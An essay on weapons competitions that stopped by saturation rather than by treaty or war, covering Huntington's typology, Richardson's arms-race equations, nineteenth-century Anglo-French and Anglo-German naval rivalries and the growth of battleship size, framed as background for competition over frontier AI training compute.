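# Weapons competitions that ended by saturation rather than agreement, and what they imply for frontier AI

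## What it means for a weapons competition to stop by saturation

A weapons competition stops by saturation when the measure that rivals compete over, such as the weight of a ship, the top speed of an aircraft or the number of warheads, stops growing because the next increase is not worth its cost. This happens without a treaty or a war, and the rivalry continues. The race to build battleships stopped by agreement, when five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922. Decades later, fighter aircraft stopped getting faster in what looks like a case of saturation, since no government had agreed to a limit and the United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies.

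The idea now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and governments compete over these models, and one measure of the competition is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If weapons competitions have often been self-limiting, the competition in AI might be too. To tell whether past competitions were self-limiting, we have to distinguish saturation from several endings that resemble it.

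### How an arms race ends

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as a progressive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Each side has to be responding to the other. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s for reasons apparently unrelated to any other power's fleet, so Huntington did not count that growth as part of a race. Nor would there be a race if every state built up to a fixed level of its own choosing.

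Huntington, a political scientist, listed three ways for a race to end. The rivals may go to war, as France and Germany did in 1914 after three years of enlarging their armies against each other. They may reach an agreement, by treaty or informally. Or one side may keep the balance it wants until the other concedes, as France did in the mid-1860s when it stopped challenging Britain's three-to-two lead at sea.

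Some races end because the underlying quarrel is settled. According to *Arms Race* (Downs and Moran, 2018), Britain's naval race with France and Russia lost its purpose when the ententes of 1904 and 1907 ended the colonial rivalries behind it. Saturation is a fifth ending, which Huntington's list omits. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, the editor described several of the races as having "petered out". That phrase, like "fading out", covers any race that ends without war or agreement, including through concessions or a settled quarrel, so not every race that faded out ended by saturation.

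Saturation is hard to distinguish from agreement because expense drives both. Moran writes that Britain, the United States and Japan negotiated in 1922 because they judged that the costs of a new naval race would far outweigh the gains. Argentina and Chile limited their navies by treaty in 1902 after a decade of arming had strained both treasuries. Huntington thought that expense leads to a negotiated end only when it falls about equally on both sides, since a state that can easily afford the race will refuse its poorer rival's offer to end it. A race ended by saturation if each state would have stopped without any promise from the other, but tacit understandings make that difficult to establish. Downs describes game-theory models in which two rivals, after years of matching each other, learn to hold back together, and from outside this can look just like each state stopping for its own reasons.

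### Why a state would stop adding

A state gains by buying another missile as long as the missile is worth more to it than the money would be elsewhere, and it should stop when the value of the next missile has fallen to its cost. The encyclopedia entry *Economics of Defense* gives the general principle as "make any resource shift that yields more than it costs". US Ambassador Paul Nitze used a version of this principle in 1985, when he demanded that any new missile defence be "cost effective at the margin", or cheap enough to keep adding to (Costlow 2022, *A Curious Criterion*).

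All three causes of saturation work through this rule. The cost of each further unit may rise until it exceeds the unit's value. Physical limits may raise the cost, because each gain near a limit takes more spending than the last, and at the limit no amount of spending brings further gains. Or the value of each further unit may fall while its cost stays the same, which economists call diminishing returns.

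The value of additional warheads can fall quickly. Suppose a rival has 100 targets worth attacking, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. The first 100 warheads destroy about 80 targets. A second 100, aimed at the same list, destroy about 16 of the remaining 20, and a third 100 destroy about three more. The third 100 cost as much as the first but destroy only about one twenty-fifth as many targets.

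Alain Enthoven, an economist who went to the Pentagon in 1961 to advise Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, made what he called a "flat-of-the-curve" argument. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, he describes a graph of targets destroyed against dollars spent. The line flattens once the attacker has aimed at everything that matters.

Enthoven's account of the B-70 bomber has high cost and low value working together. The Air Force had spent decades buying bombers that flew higher, faster and farther than their predecessors, since a bomber with more height and speed had a better chance of outrunning fighters. The B-70 continued the line. But surface-to-air missiles could reach it in flight, intercontinental missiles could destroy it on its few bases, and it was extremely expensive beside the missiles that could do its job. The Kennedy administration dropped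 it and sped up two weapons that could survive a surprise attack, the Polaris submarine and the Minuteman missile. (So the arms race with the Soviet Union did not slow down. It changed weapons.)

Returns do not always diminish smoothly, though. Huntington observed that a state with twice its rival's strength seldom finds it worthwhile to seek three times, and that a much weaker state gains little by becoming slightly less weak. On this view, the next ship is worth most when the two fleets are nearly equal, so a race is hardest to leave then. Returns may also increase over some range. Hoag (1967), in *Increasing Returns in Military Production Functions*, starts from the maxim that a commander should bring "an absolutely superior force" to every battle. Where added units make one another more effective in this way, each is worth more than the one before, and a state following the rule has no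 reason to stop.

Governments also do not reliably follow the rule. *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) compares the American armed services to a college student living on a father's money, because how much they get depends on how much they ask for and how they plan to spend it. Budgets came out of bargaining, and hardly anyone asked whether the choices were efficient. A state can therefore keep buying a weapon well past saturation, or stop well short of it because of a budget fight. Even when a weapon's growth ends where the rule predicts, it may have ended for another reason, so the record of the decision matters more than the shape of the growth curve.

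### Richardson's model of action and reaction

The rule so far concerns one state. In a race the rival is adding arms too, and each addition on one side raises the value of the next unit on the other. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described the process with a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in this form, where x and y are the arms of countries A and B at time t:

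dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow or shrink. The coefficient k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and l measures how strongly B reacts to A's. The terms with a and b represent what Richardson called fatigue, the expense and strain of keeping up an arsenal, which slows a country's buildup in proportion to the arms it already has. The constants g and h are grievances. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a grievance is positive when a country is dissatisfied and negative when it is content, and it acts even if the other side has no arms. Two dissatisfied countries that disarmed completely would start rearming at once, at the rates g and h.

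One can read the first equation as the stopping rule applied over time. If ky + g is the value to A of one more unit and ax is its cost, A adds arms while the value exceeds the cost and stops when the two are equal. Richardson himself thought the equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith points out that later theorists derived similar equations from rational strategies, and that the mathematics is consistent with both interpretations.

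Setting both rates to zero gives the levels at which neither side wants to move:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The race settles at these levels when fatigue outweighs reaction, meaning ab is greater than kl. If kl is greater, each side's additions provoke the other faster than fatigue restrains it.

With k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and time in years, the formula gives (10 + 5) / (1 − 0.25) = 20 units of arms for each country. Starting from nothing, each country adds 10 units a year at first. The rate falls to 5 when each has 10 units and to zero when each has 20. If k and l are 1.2 instead, each country is still adding 14 units a year when it reaches 20 units, and the rate keeps rising.

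| Years from zero arms | Arms of each side, k = l = 0.5 | Arms of each side, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 319 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 2,680 |

For the faster race, the formula gives a balancing level of minus 50 for each side, and two countries that start with any arms only move further from it.

The settled race is the model's version of saturation. Both countries still hold their full grievance of 10 and neither has promised anything, but neither adds another unit. If the grievances g and h dropped to zero in the first example, both arsenals would shrink toward nothing. In the second example, that change would not stop the race, because the two armed countries would go on provoking each other. Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the rival's total. That race always settles,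 however strong the reaction (at 10 each with a reaction of 1.2 and the other numbers as before). He rejected this version as inadequate because arms races do occur.

Real data fit the model poorly. Richardson did get one striking result, from the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances behaved alike and plotted the total's yearly growth against its size. The four points fell almost on a straight line, with a slope that implied an unstable race. But four points are very few, and Rattinger (1976) notes in *Econometrics and Arms Races* that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must account for more than 99 per cent of the variation before the fit is statistically significant. Most arms races are short and the figures for them unreliable, so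 researchers can expect biased results from such models.

Smith attributes the trouble partly to the model's vagueness. Richardson did not specify whether x meant money, warships or hostility, and estimates change with the choice. Different processes can also produce the same curve. If the arms industries in two countries each push up spending for domestic reasons, spending will grow exponentially even though neither country is reacting to the other. Surveys of the evidence have found few stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Their spending seemed to follow the model from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship appears to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

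### Three questions for every case

A flat curve can have as many explanations as a rising one, so we have to answer three questions about each historical case before counting it as saturation.

Whether a weapons competition has stopped growing depends on which measure one follows. Huntington distinguished a quantitative race, in which rivals multiply the weapons they already have, from a qualitative race, in which they replace those weapons with better ones. A quantitative race takes a growing share of national income, so rising cost constrains it directly. A qualitative race need not cost more in total. When the United States adopted nuclear weapons across its forces between 1953 and 1956, its military budget first dropped and then recovered only slightly, because cuts elsewhere more than paid for the new weapons. Numbers can therefore level off while quality keeps improving, and the reverse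 can happen too. The measure also has to stay flat for the competition to count as over. Germany's rulers believed that their Army Law of 1893 had made the army too strong for any rival to match, and they stopped building it up. In 1911 they found that it was inferior to the combined forces of France and Russia.

To count as saturation, a competition must have stopped without agreement, war or the end of the quarrel. Whether it did can depend on how the race is dated. Huntington dated the end of the Anglo-German naval race to 1912, when relations improved and Germany accepted a British lead in capital ships, so in his account it ended in peace. Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, cites the political scientist John Mueller's objection that one could as well extend the race to 1914, in which case it ended in war. A concession also fails the test, since a state that accepts its rival's lead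 has given up the claim that drove the race. Evidence for saturation would show that a state could have gone further, still had a rival to worry about, and decided that the next step was not worth taking.

*Did the rivalry move elsewhere?* Such a move is substitution, and Huntington's qualitative race consists almost entirely of it, because each new weapon starts a new contest in which the old lead counts for less. Treaties can have the same effect. Gray quotes Hedley Bull's judgement that the 1922 treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines", and by 1927 the cruisers had become a serious source of friction between Britain and the United States. The original measure can still saturate when there is substitution, but the case is then a much weaker precedent for a rivalry that limits itself. The B-70, which the United States gave up for missiles, is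 one of these weaker precedents.

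## Naval and land rivalries that faded without a treaty, 1840–1912

Between 1840 and 1912, four arms races among the European great powers died down without a treaty or a war between the competitors. Britain raced France at sea until 1866, France and Russia together until 1904, and Germany until 1912. On land, France and Germany enlarged their armies against each other for about twenty years and then stopped. Most of these races ended because the weaker side gave up or the quarrel eased, though all four could look like saturation on a graph of ships or soldiers. The nearest thing to saturation in the period was in the thickness of warships' armour.

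### Britain and France at sea, 1840–66

For almost a century the French navy had about two-thirds as many seamen as the British. In 1841, Huntington writes, after the two countries fell out over the Middle East, France suddenly raised its number almost to Britain's. Britain could always outspend France on sailing ships of the line, the large warships that fought fleet battles, so France did better by changing the type of ship. In 1850 it launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun ship with a screw propeller and a speed of 13 knots. Britain had nothing to match it for two years. French yards concentrated on building steamships and converting sailing ships to steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line.

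Britain then pulled ahead in steam, but France was already switching to ironclads, warships protected by iron plate. It had stopped laying down wooden ships of the line in 1856, and it began four ironclads in 1858. It launched the first in November 1859, thirteen months before Britain launched its first. The Admiralty was still building in wood, and in 1861 it made the largest request for timber in its history. France started ten more ironclads in the autumn of 1860. London learned of them only the following February and responded with nine of its own.

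| Date | Type of ship | France | Britain | French total as a share of British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Sailing ships of the line | 45 | 73 | 62% |
| 1858 | Sailing ships of the line | 10 | 35 | 29% |
| 1858 | Steam ships of the line | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| 1861 | Steam ships of the line, afloat | 35 | 53 | 66% |
| May 1861 | Ironclads, built or building | 15 | 7 | 214% |
| 1866 | Ironclads | 13 | 19 | 68% |

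(The French ironclad total falls between 1861 and 1866 presumably because the later count leaves out unfinished ships.)

Twice a new type of ship gave France a lead or parity, and each time French strength fell back to about two-thirds of Britain's. Huntington thinks France equalled or led Britain in ironclads from 1860 to 1865. In *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016), the historian David Stevenson says Britain kept its numerical advantage throughout. Both can be right if Stevenson is counting whole fleets. Britain had more money and a much bigger iron industry, and it found crews more easily than France had expected, so a French lead could last only until British yards began building the new type.

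Britain's naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, as ironclads replaced wooden ships. This fits Huntington's view that a qualitative race need not cost more in total, and that spending jumps only when a navy tries to keep both the old ships and the new. Spending in 1859 was unusually high because of an invasion panic in England. Even so, rising naval spending cannot have forced Britain to stop.

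For nearly twenty years afterwards, neither country's spending moved much, although neither had promised the other anything. Britain spent between £9.5 million and £10.5 million a year from 1865 to 1884, apart from a crisis in 1876–77, and France spent between £6.5 million and £7.5 million. The plateau was real, but it depended on France conceding Britain's old 3:2 lead, which Britain had shown it could and would defend. Prussia's defeat of Austria in 1866 also forced Napoleon III to put his army first, although Stevenson notes that the naval competition was slackening before that.

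### Guns against armour

The contest between guns and armour continued after the ship counts settled. Iron plate kept out the shells of 1860, so gunmakers built bigger guns, and shipbuilders answered with thicker plate. HMS *Inflexible*, which joined the British fleet in 1881, had up to 24 inches of iron and four 16-inch guns. The armour was so heavy that the ship could carry it only around the middle of the hull. For a given weight of armour, doubling the thickness halves the area it covers, so each extra inch left more of the ship exposed.

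Better materials then made the extra inches unnecessary. The British *Majestic* class of the mid-1890s had 9 inches of steel with a hardened face, and an inch of it resisted a shell about as well as two inches of iron. The armor protected somewhat less at its thickest than *Inflexible*'s, but it covered more of the hull. Guns also shrank, because slower-burning powder in a longer barrel pushes on the shell for longer. A 12-inch gun of the 1890s fired a shell half the weight of *Inflexible*'s at about one and a half times the speed. Since energy rises with the square of speed, the lighter shell left the gun with slightly more energy (0.5 × 1.5² ≈ 1.1).

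Armour thickness and gun calibre stopped growing because designers had found more efficient ways to improve protection and firepower. Stopping power per inch and energy per shell kept rising. The two measures otherwise meet most of the criteria for saturation, since no treaty limited them, the naval powers were still rivals, and any of them could have built thicker plate or wider guns. After about fifteen years at 12 inches, British battleship guns grew again to 13.5 inches and then 15, as dreadnoughts also grew in weight.

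By the mid-1880s, according to *Arms Race*, thirty years of rapid change had left the main fleets with ill-matched ships, costs were rising sharply, and admirals could not agree whether to fight with guns or by ramming. In 1886 the Admiralty suspended orders for new capital ships, the largest warships, until it could work out how to protect them from torpedoes. It stopped because it doubted the value of the next ship, which is the reasoning behind saturation, but the doubt lasted only about three years.

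### France and Germany on land, 1874–94

France began rebuilding its army almost immediately after Germany defeated it in 1871, and by 1875 it had made enough progress that German leaders considered a preventive war. They enlarged their own army instead. The German army bill of 1880, justified in its preamble by reforms abroad, added 25,000 men. In 1887 Bismarck used the French general Georges Boulanger's campaign for a bigger army to win approval for another German expansion. France reorganised its army in 1889 and made a much larger share of its young men liable for service. Germany added 20,000 men in 1890 and made a still larger increase in 1893, citing recent French and Russian ones, after which both sides slackened.

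Huntington argues that the competition settled down because tensions eased. The balance had also changed, because France allied with Russia between 1891 and 1894, which gave it a second army to set against Germany's. Stevenson adds that Germany and Austria were still the stronger side when the competition settled down, and that the Franco-Russian naval race with Britain was part of the reason.

Germany's side of the land rivalry with France comes close to saturation. After the law of 1893, Germany's rulers thought they had reached sufficiency, a level that is enough whatever the rival adds, even though France was still an opponent and had promised them nothing. Germany made no substantial addition to its army's manpower until the winter of 1911–12. But what counted as enough depended on the French and Russian armies, which kept changing, and on estimates that could be badly wrong. In 1914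 the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

Huntington argues that a state can rarely afford two arms races at once against different powers in different kinds of force, and Germany's choices support this. It built up its army until the mid-1890s, its fleet from 1898, and its army again from 1912. Its land race with France and its naval race with Britain each died down as Germany shifted money and effort to the other.

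### Britain against France and Russia at sea, 1884–1904

The Naval Defence Act of 1889 ended the Admiralty's hesitation over battleships and adopted the "two-power standard", which required the Royal Navy to be at least as strong as the next two navies combined. It provided for ten battleships, 42 cruisers and 18 torpedo gunboats in five years, at twice the annual spending rate of the previous decade.

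The British government intended a programme of this size to discourage its rivals from building, but it failed. According to *Arms Race*, France announced a similar programme in 1891 and Russia laid down more battleships. Britain added three battleships to its original ten and was still two short of its standard. In 1894–95 it started a second five-year plan for seven more, soon raised to twelve.

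After that, France and Russia could not catch up with Britain even together, yet both kept enlarging their navies for another ten years. If an extra battleship was worth having only for the chance of overtaking Britain, they should have stopped around 1895. Either they wanted the ships for other reasons or, as often happens with military budgets, nobody asked whether more ships were still worth building.

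This race is no evidence for saturation, because it ended for reasons that had little to do with the value of the next ship. The French navy declined under Camille Pelletan, who became navy minister in 1902. Japan destroyed most of Russia's Pacific and Baltic fleets in 1904–05, so one of the three competitors lost much of its navy in a war, though not with Britain. The ententes of 1904 and 1907 settled Britain's colonial disputes with France and Russia. Britain still faced naval pressure after the race ended. Keeping its lead had forced the Royal Navy to reduce its squadrons in American and East Asian waters, and by then Germany was building a fleet across the North Sea.

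### Tirpitz's risk theory and the Dreadnought

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, Germany's naval secretary, started the German naval programme with the Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900. At first he wanted a fleet smaller than Britain's but strong enough that, if the two fought, Britain would lose so many ships that France or Russia could overpower what was left. Under this "risk theory", a British government that saw the danger would avoid war and take German wishes more seriously. If Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of winning, and Tirpitz believed Britain could neither pay for 90 nor find the crews (Seligmann 2016, *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*).

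Tirpitz also expected his ships to be cheap, Seligmann explains in a chapter for Mahnken and colleagues. They would fight only in the North Sea, so they did not need long range or roomy quarters. Conscripts could man them, because a fleet meant mainly for political pressure did not have to be ready for battle all year. The ships could be smaller than British ones and carry smaller guns. Tirpitz also expected that Britain would always have to keep some of its battleships on distant stations.

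Huntington finds two fallacies in the theory. A weaker German fleet was unlikely to do serious damage to a stronger British one, and the German programme helped push Britain towards France and Russia, the powers that were supposed to attack Britain once its fleet was weakened.

Britain competed on design as well as numbers. Admiral John Fisher, who became the navy's professional head in 1904, wanted each new class of ship to outdo the one before. British yards built faster than anyone else's, so Fisher reasoned that Britain could replace outdated ships quickly while its rivals were left with half-finished ones. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, had turbine engines and a main battery of uniformly big guns, and it outclassed every other battleship afloat.

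In the short run the *Dreadnought* helped Germany, because it removed most of the value of older battleships, of which Britain had 63 and Germany 26. In 1908 Britain led by only 12 to 9 in the new type, counting ships that each government had authorised. Germany could now think about parity, but its dreadnoughts (battleships and battle cruisers together) never exceeded 64 per cent of Britain's, the level they reached in 1911.

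Huntington uses the *Dreadnought* as another example of a new weapon that did not raise spending. British naval expenditure fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, which he describes as the five years after the ship's introduction. The dates do not quite support him, because about half of that period came before the launch. Fisher had also got the job because he was willing to cut the budget. The saving did not last, and by 1913–14 the navy's estimates had reached £48.7 million. A battleship that cost £1.8 million in 1906 had a successor that cost £3.0 million. Switching to a new weapon may lower a budget while money moves out of the old one, but once both sides are building up stocks of the new weapon, spending rises as it would in any quantitative race.

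Some "revisionist" historians doubt that there was a race at all. They hold that British admirals cared mainly about France and Russia and were hardly troubled by the German fleet. If so, Britain was not reacting to Germany, and the rivalry would not count as an arms race under Huntington's definition. Seligmann replies that Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914, and that their station was the North Sea, facing Germany. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, dates Britain's shift of concern to Germany later than Seligmann does. He argues that other threats drove British building until well after 1906, and that Germany became a main concern only by about 1908. The race proper would then have lasted about four years.

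### How the Anglo-German race ended

Britain and Germany both felt the cost of the naval race, but Germany felt it more. Its naval budget rose by 105 per cent, from 233 million marks in 1905 to 479 million in 1914, while Britain's estimates rose by 32 per cent over roughly the same years. In 1909 the British government raised new taxes in its "People's Budget", which led to a constitutional crisis. In the same year a German government fell because it could not get its tax reform through the Reichstag, the national parliament. Bönker argues that the race was decided almost as soon as it started, and that clear-headed observers in both countries could see it.

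Negotiations between Britain and Germany failed. Britain made nearly all the proposals between 1905 and 1912, and the Germans saw them as attempts to freeze the race while Britain was well ahead (Huntington thinks the Germans were right). Germany wanted a political understanding before it would limit its fleet. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin in February 1912 and returned without an agreement, and Tirpitz had enough influence to block any deal he disliked.

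In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who had taken over the Admiralty the previous October, announced to Parliament a rule in place of a treaty: Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also offered a "naval holiday": if Germany left out its three ships for 1913, Britain would leave out five. Churchill made two more versions of the offer in 1913, and Germany accepted neither (Maurer, 2014).

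Churchill threatened to build two ships for every extra German one, so each additional battleship would have left Germany weaker relative to Britain. The British standard was sixteen dreadnoughts to Germany's ten, which put the German fleet at 62.5 per cent of the British. If Germany had built ten more and Britain twenty, the count would have been 36 to 20, and the German fleet would have dropped to about 56 per cent of the British. The Kaiser still wanted more ships, but according to Maurer, Tirpitz had come to think by the spring of 1914 that more building would only strengthen Churchill's hand.

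The closest evidence of saturation in the Anglo-German naval race is Tirpitz's judgement that the next ship would do harm, which he made while Germany still had a live quarrel with Britain and the yards to keep building. He held that view only as long as he believed that Britain would keep its word and could afford to.

Tirpitz had already accepted the ratio in public in February 1913, when he told the Reichstag's budget committee that the German navy need have no misgivings about sixteen British ships to ten German. The two governments had reached no agreement, although the New York Times' *Germany Accepts British Fleet Ratio* (1913) reported that one Berlin newspaper took his statement to mean they had. On paper he gave up little, since his original plan aimed at two German ships to three British, or 67 per cent, and he had achieved 64 per cent in his best year. He gave up more by abandoning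 parity and the hope that the fleet would make Britain give way. Huntington treats this as a concession, as he does France's retreat in the 1860s.

Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, sees something closer to a tacit agreement. On this reading, the two governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to arm but both do better if both hold back. Both concluded that restraint served them better, and Churchill's rule of answering each German move in kind kept them to it. Stevenson also describes London and Berlin as settling tacitly into a ratio of about 3:2.

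The German record is evidence against any deep understanding between the rivals. In February 1914 the Kaiser told his chancellor that he wanted the whole subject of arms limitation "rolled up and put away for good". Germany held back mainly because it lacked the money and could not win.

The German army was competing with the navy for money, and after a confrontation with France over Morocco in 1911, Germany put its land forces first. The number of capital ships it started each year fell from four to two, partly because the law of 1908 had set the rate of four for only four years. Tirpitz also had to drop a further navy bill that he had planned for 1913. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018), the army's General Staff pressed for the money because it wanted to fight before Russia finished modernising its forces. The work notes that British scholars have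 usually taken the shift as a sign that Germany knew it had lost the naval race. If the General Staff's concern about Russia was the main motive, Germany might have cut its shipbuilding even if the naval race had been going well.

The naval rivalry also continued after 1912. Germany's navy law that year added 15,000 officers and men to keep more of the fleet ready for battle all year. Churchill dropped his plans to trim the budget and instead put more British ships in full commission. In the spring of 1914 Tirpitz asked for another 150 to 200 million marks to improve readiness, but the chancellor refused. By then Germany had 26 dreadnoughts built or building, 58 per cent of Britain's 45.

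## Battleship size from 1905 to the present

While Britain and Germany competed over the number of battleships, the ships also got heavier. HMS *Dreadnought*, begun in 1905, weighed about 17,900 tons. In 1921 the Admiralty ordered ships of 48,400 tons. New battleships then stayed near 35,000 tons for about fifteen years, and no navy has begun one since the Second World War. A treaty caused the first halt in growth, and the second came in the middle of a war, when aircraft took over the battleship's role, although either halt could look like saturation on a graph.

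### Why each ship was bigger than the last

Warships had long been growing, but slowly. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the largest British line-of-battle ships went from 4,200 tons in 1804 to 10,690 in 1863. Four decades later, *Dreadnought* was only two-thirds heavier than the 1863 ship. Over the next sixteen years, the weight of new designs rose 2.7-fold.

| Ship or class | Country | Begun or ordered | Weight (tons) | Main guns | Speed (knots) |
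|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* | Britain | 1905 | 17,900 | ten 12-inch | 21 |
| *Orion* | Britain | 1909 | 22,000 | ten 13.5-inch | 21 |
| *Queen Elizabeth* | Britain | 1912 | 27,500 | eight 15-inch | 24 |
| *Colorado* | US | 1917 | 32,600 | eight 16-inch | 21 |
| *South Dakota* (cancelled) | US | 1920 | 43,200 | twelve 16-inch | 23 |
| G3 (cancelled) | Britain | 1921 | 48,400 | nine 16-inch | 31 |
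| *Nelson* | Britain | 1922 | 33,500 | nine 16-inch | 23 |
| *North Carolina* | US | 1937 | 35,000 | nine 16-inch | 28 |
| *Yamato* | Japan | 1937 | 64,000 | nine 18-inch | 27 |
| *Iowa* | US | 1940 | 45,000 | nine 16-inch | 33 |
| *Montana* (cancelled) | US | 1940 | 60,500 | twelve 16-inch | 28 |

The weights down to 1920 include part of the ship's fuel. From the G3 onwards they are standard displacement, which leaves out fuel and reserve feed water for the boilers, so the table slightly understates the growth. (The Admiralty called the G3 a battle cruiser, but it had armour as thick as any battleship's.)

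The growth started with the guns. Only heavy guns could get through heavy armour, and heavier guns needed bigger turrets, which needed a wider hull. A shell's weight rises with roughly the cube of its diameter, so going from 12 inches to 15 should nearly double it (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). The British shell more than doubled, from 850 pounds to 1,920, because the designers also made it longer. Designers also tried to give a ship enough armour to resist guns like its own. The waterline armour belt thickened from 11 inches in *Dreadnought* to 13 in the *Queen Elizabeth* and 14 in the G3.

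Speed added weight too. The engine power a ship needs rises with about the cube of its speed, and a long hull wastes less of that power on making waves. The US Navy's second *South Dakota* class, begun in 1939, weighed 35,000 tons, was 680 feet long and needed 130,000 horsepower to reach 27.5 knots. The *Iowa* class had the same number of 16-inch guns and very similar armour, but it weighed 45,000 tons, was 887 feet long and needed 212,000 horsepower to reach 33 knots. Nearly all of the extra 10,000 tons went toward the higher speed.

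Larger ships could also devote a greater share of their weight to guns, engines or thicker plate. Enlarging every dimension by 26 per cent doubles a ship's weight but increases its surface by only 59 per cent, so the share of total weight taken up by plates of the same thickness falls by about a fifth.

In 1906 Alfred Thayer Mahan, the best-known naval strategist of the day, argued that the US Navy should have more ships of moderate size instead of fewer, bigger ones. William Sims, the officer in charge of the navy's gunnery training, replied that big ships could concentrate their fire. Battleships fought in a line, each taking up perhaps 500 yards. Eight ships with ten heavy guns each made a line 4,000 yards long. Older ships had four each, so the same eighty guns needed twenty ships and 10,000 yards, and the ships at one end might be out of range of the enemy at the other. This was a case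 of the increasing returns that Hoag described, and Sims won the argument.

### Docks, canals and Congress

In 1905 the US Congress tried to limit battleship size by law, authorising two ships of no more than 16,000 tons, which became the *South Carolina* class. The navy's designers put eight 12-inch guns on the centre line, with the inner turrets firing over the outer ones, so that all eight could fire to either side. *Dreadnought* had ten guns but could fire only eight to a side. The American ships could fire as many on 1,900 fewer tons, but they were slower, at 18.5 knots. In 1906 Congress dropped the cap, and the next class weighed about 20,000 tons.

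Docks and canals also limited the size of battleships, and these limits were harder to remove by a vote. Few British docks could take a ship much wider than 90 feet, and British battleships stayed close to that width until the First World War. Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal to get its dreadnoughts from the Baltic to the North Sea, and the work cost more than digging the canal had. In 1908 the US Navy asked for wider locks at Panama than the engineers had planned. It got 110 feet, and for the next thirty years it kept its battleships narrow enough to fit.

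None of these limits had stopped the growth by 1921. During the First World War, Senator Benjamin Tillman, tired of being asked for a slightly bigger battleship every year, told the navy to work out the biggest one it could build. Its designers sketched ships of up to 80,000 tons that could still fit through the Panama locks. The ships the powers ordered in 1920–21 weighed at most about 60 per cent as much.

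The cost per ton rose only slightly, from about £100 for *Dreadnought* to about £109 for *Queen Elizabeth*. But whole fleets became more expensive as every navy replaced its outdated ships with heavier ones. By 1921 Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy. These costs gave the powers a reason to negotiate over ship size, but they gave no single power a reason to build smaller ships than its rivals.

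### The treaties of 1922 to 1936

The five powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 limited the size of each battleship and of each fleet. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five powers agreed not to lay down new capital ships for ten years.

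The Washington Naval Treaty immediately cancelled most of the American building programme of 1916 and similar programmes in Britain and Japan (Hone, 2026, *Why the U.S. Navy Doesn't Build Battleships Anymore*). Of the sixteen capital ships in the American programme, the United States finished three as battleships, turned two into aircraft carriers and scrapped the other eleven.

Britain could build two new ships under the treaty because Japan and the United States already had battleships with 16-inch guns. Its designers started from the G3 and had to cut about 15,000 tons. They kept all nine guns and the thick belt, but reduced engine power from 160,000 horsepower to 45,000. The resulting ship, *Nelson*, was eight knots slower than the G3 design. The Admiralty had wanted the faster ship and could have built it, so the drop in weight after 1921 does not show that battleships had reached a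 useful maximum.

In 1930 the five powers met in London and extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, to which much of the competition had shifted. Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington system.

The second London treaty, of March 1936, therefore had only three main signatories, Britain, France and the United States. It dropped limits on fleet size but kept limits on ship size. A battleship could still weigh 35,000 tons, but its guns could be no larger than 14 inches, provided that Japan and Italy accepted the same rule by April 1937. They did not, and the gun limit went back to 16 inches. Under what became known as the escalator clause, if a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, the signatories could consult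 one another and then exceed them too.

Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships heavier than 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to say. The governments invoked the clause that spring and raised the limit to 45,000 tons in June.

Italy and Germany had wanted larger ships enough to break the limit while it was still in force and lie about it. They declared *Littorio* and *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ships weighed around 41,000.

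### What navies built when the limits lapsed

Japan began designing the *Yamato* class in 1934 and laid down the first ship in November 1937. Japan could not match the number of American battleships, so it set out to build individually better ones. The planners also reasoned that a ship with 18-inch guns would be too wide for the Panama Canal's locks, and that the Americans would hesitate to build one that could not use the canal to move between their two oceans. Japan deepened a building dock at Kure to hold *Yamato* and kept the guns secret for most of the war. The ship weighed about 64,000 tons by the treaty's definition. Hone's figure of 70,000 includes fuel.

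The United States first built up to the new limit with the *Iowa* class, at 45,000 tons. By the time it authorised the five *Montana*s in 1940, war had broken out in Europe and the limit had lapsed. They would have weighed about 60,500 tons and been about 121 feet wide, too wide for the Panama Canal's locks. The government had started work on a new set of locks 140 feet wide. The United States was willing to pay to remove a physical limit that had held for a generation and that Japan had built its strategy on.

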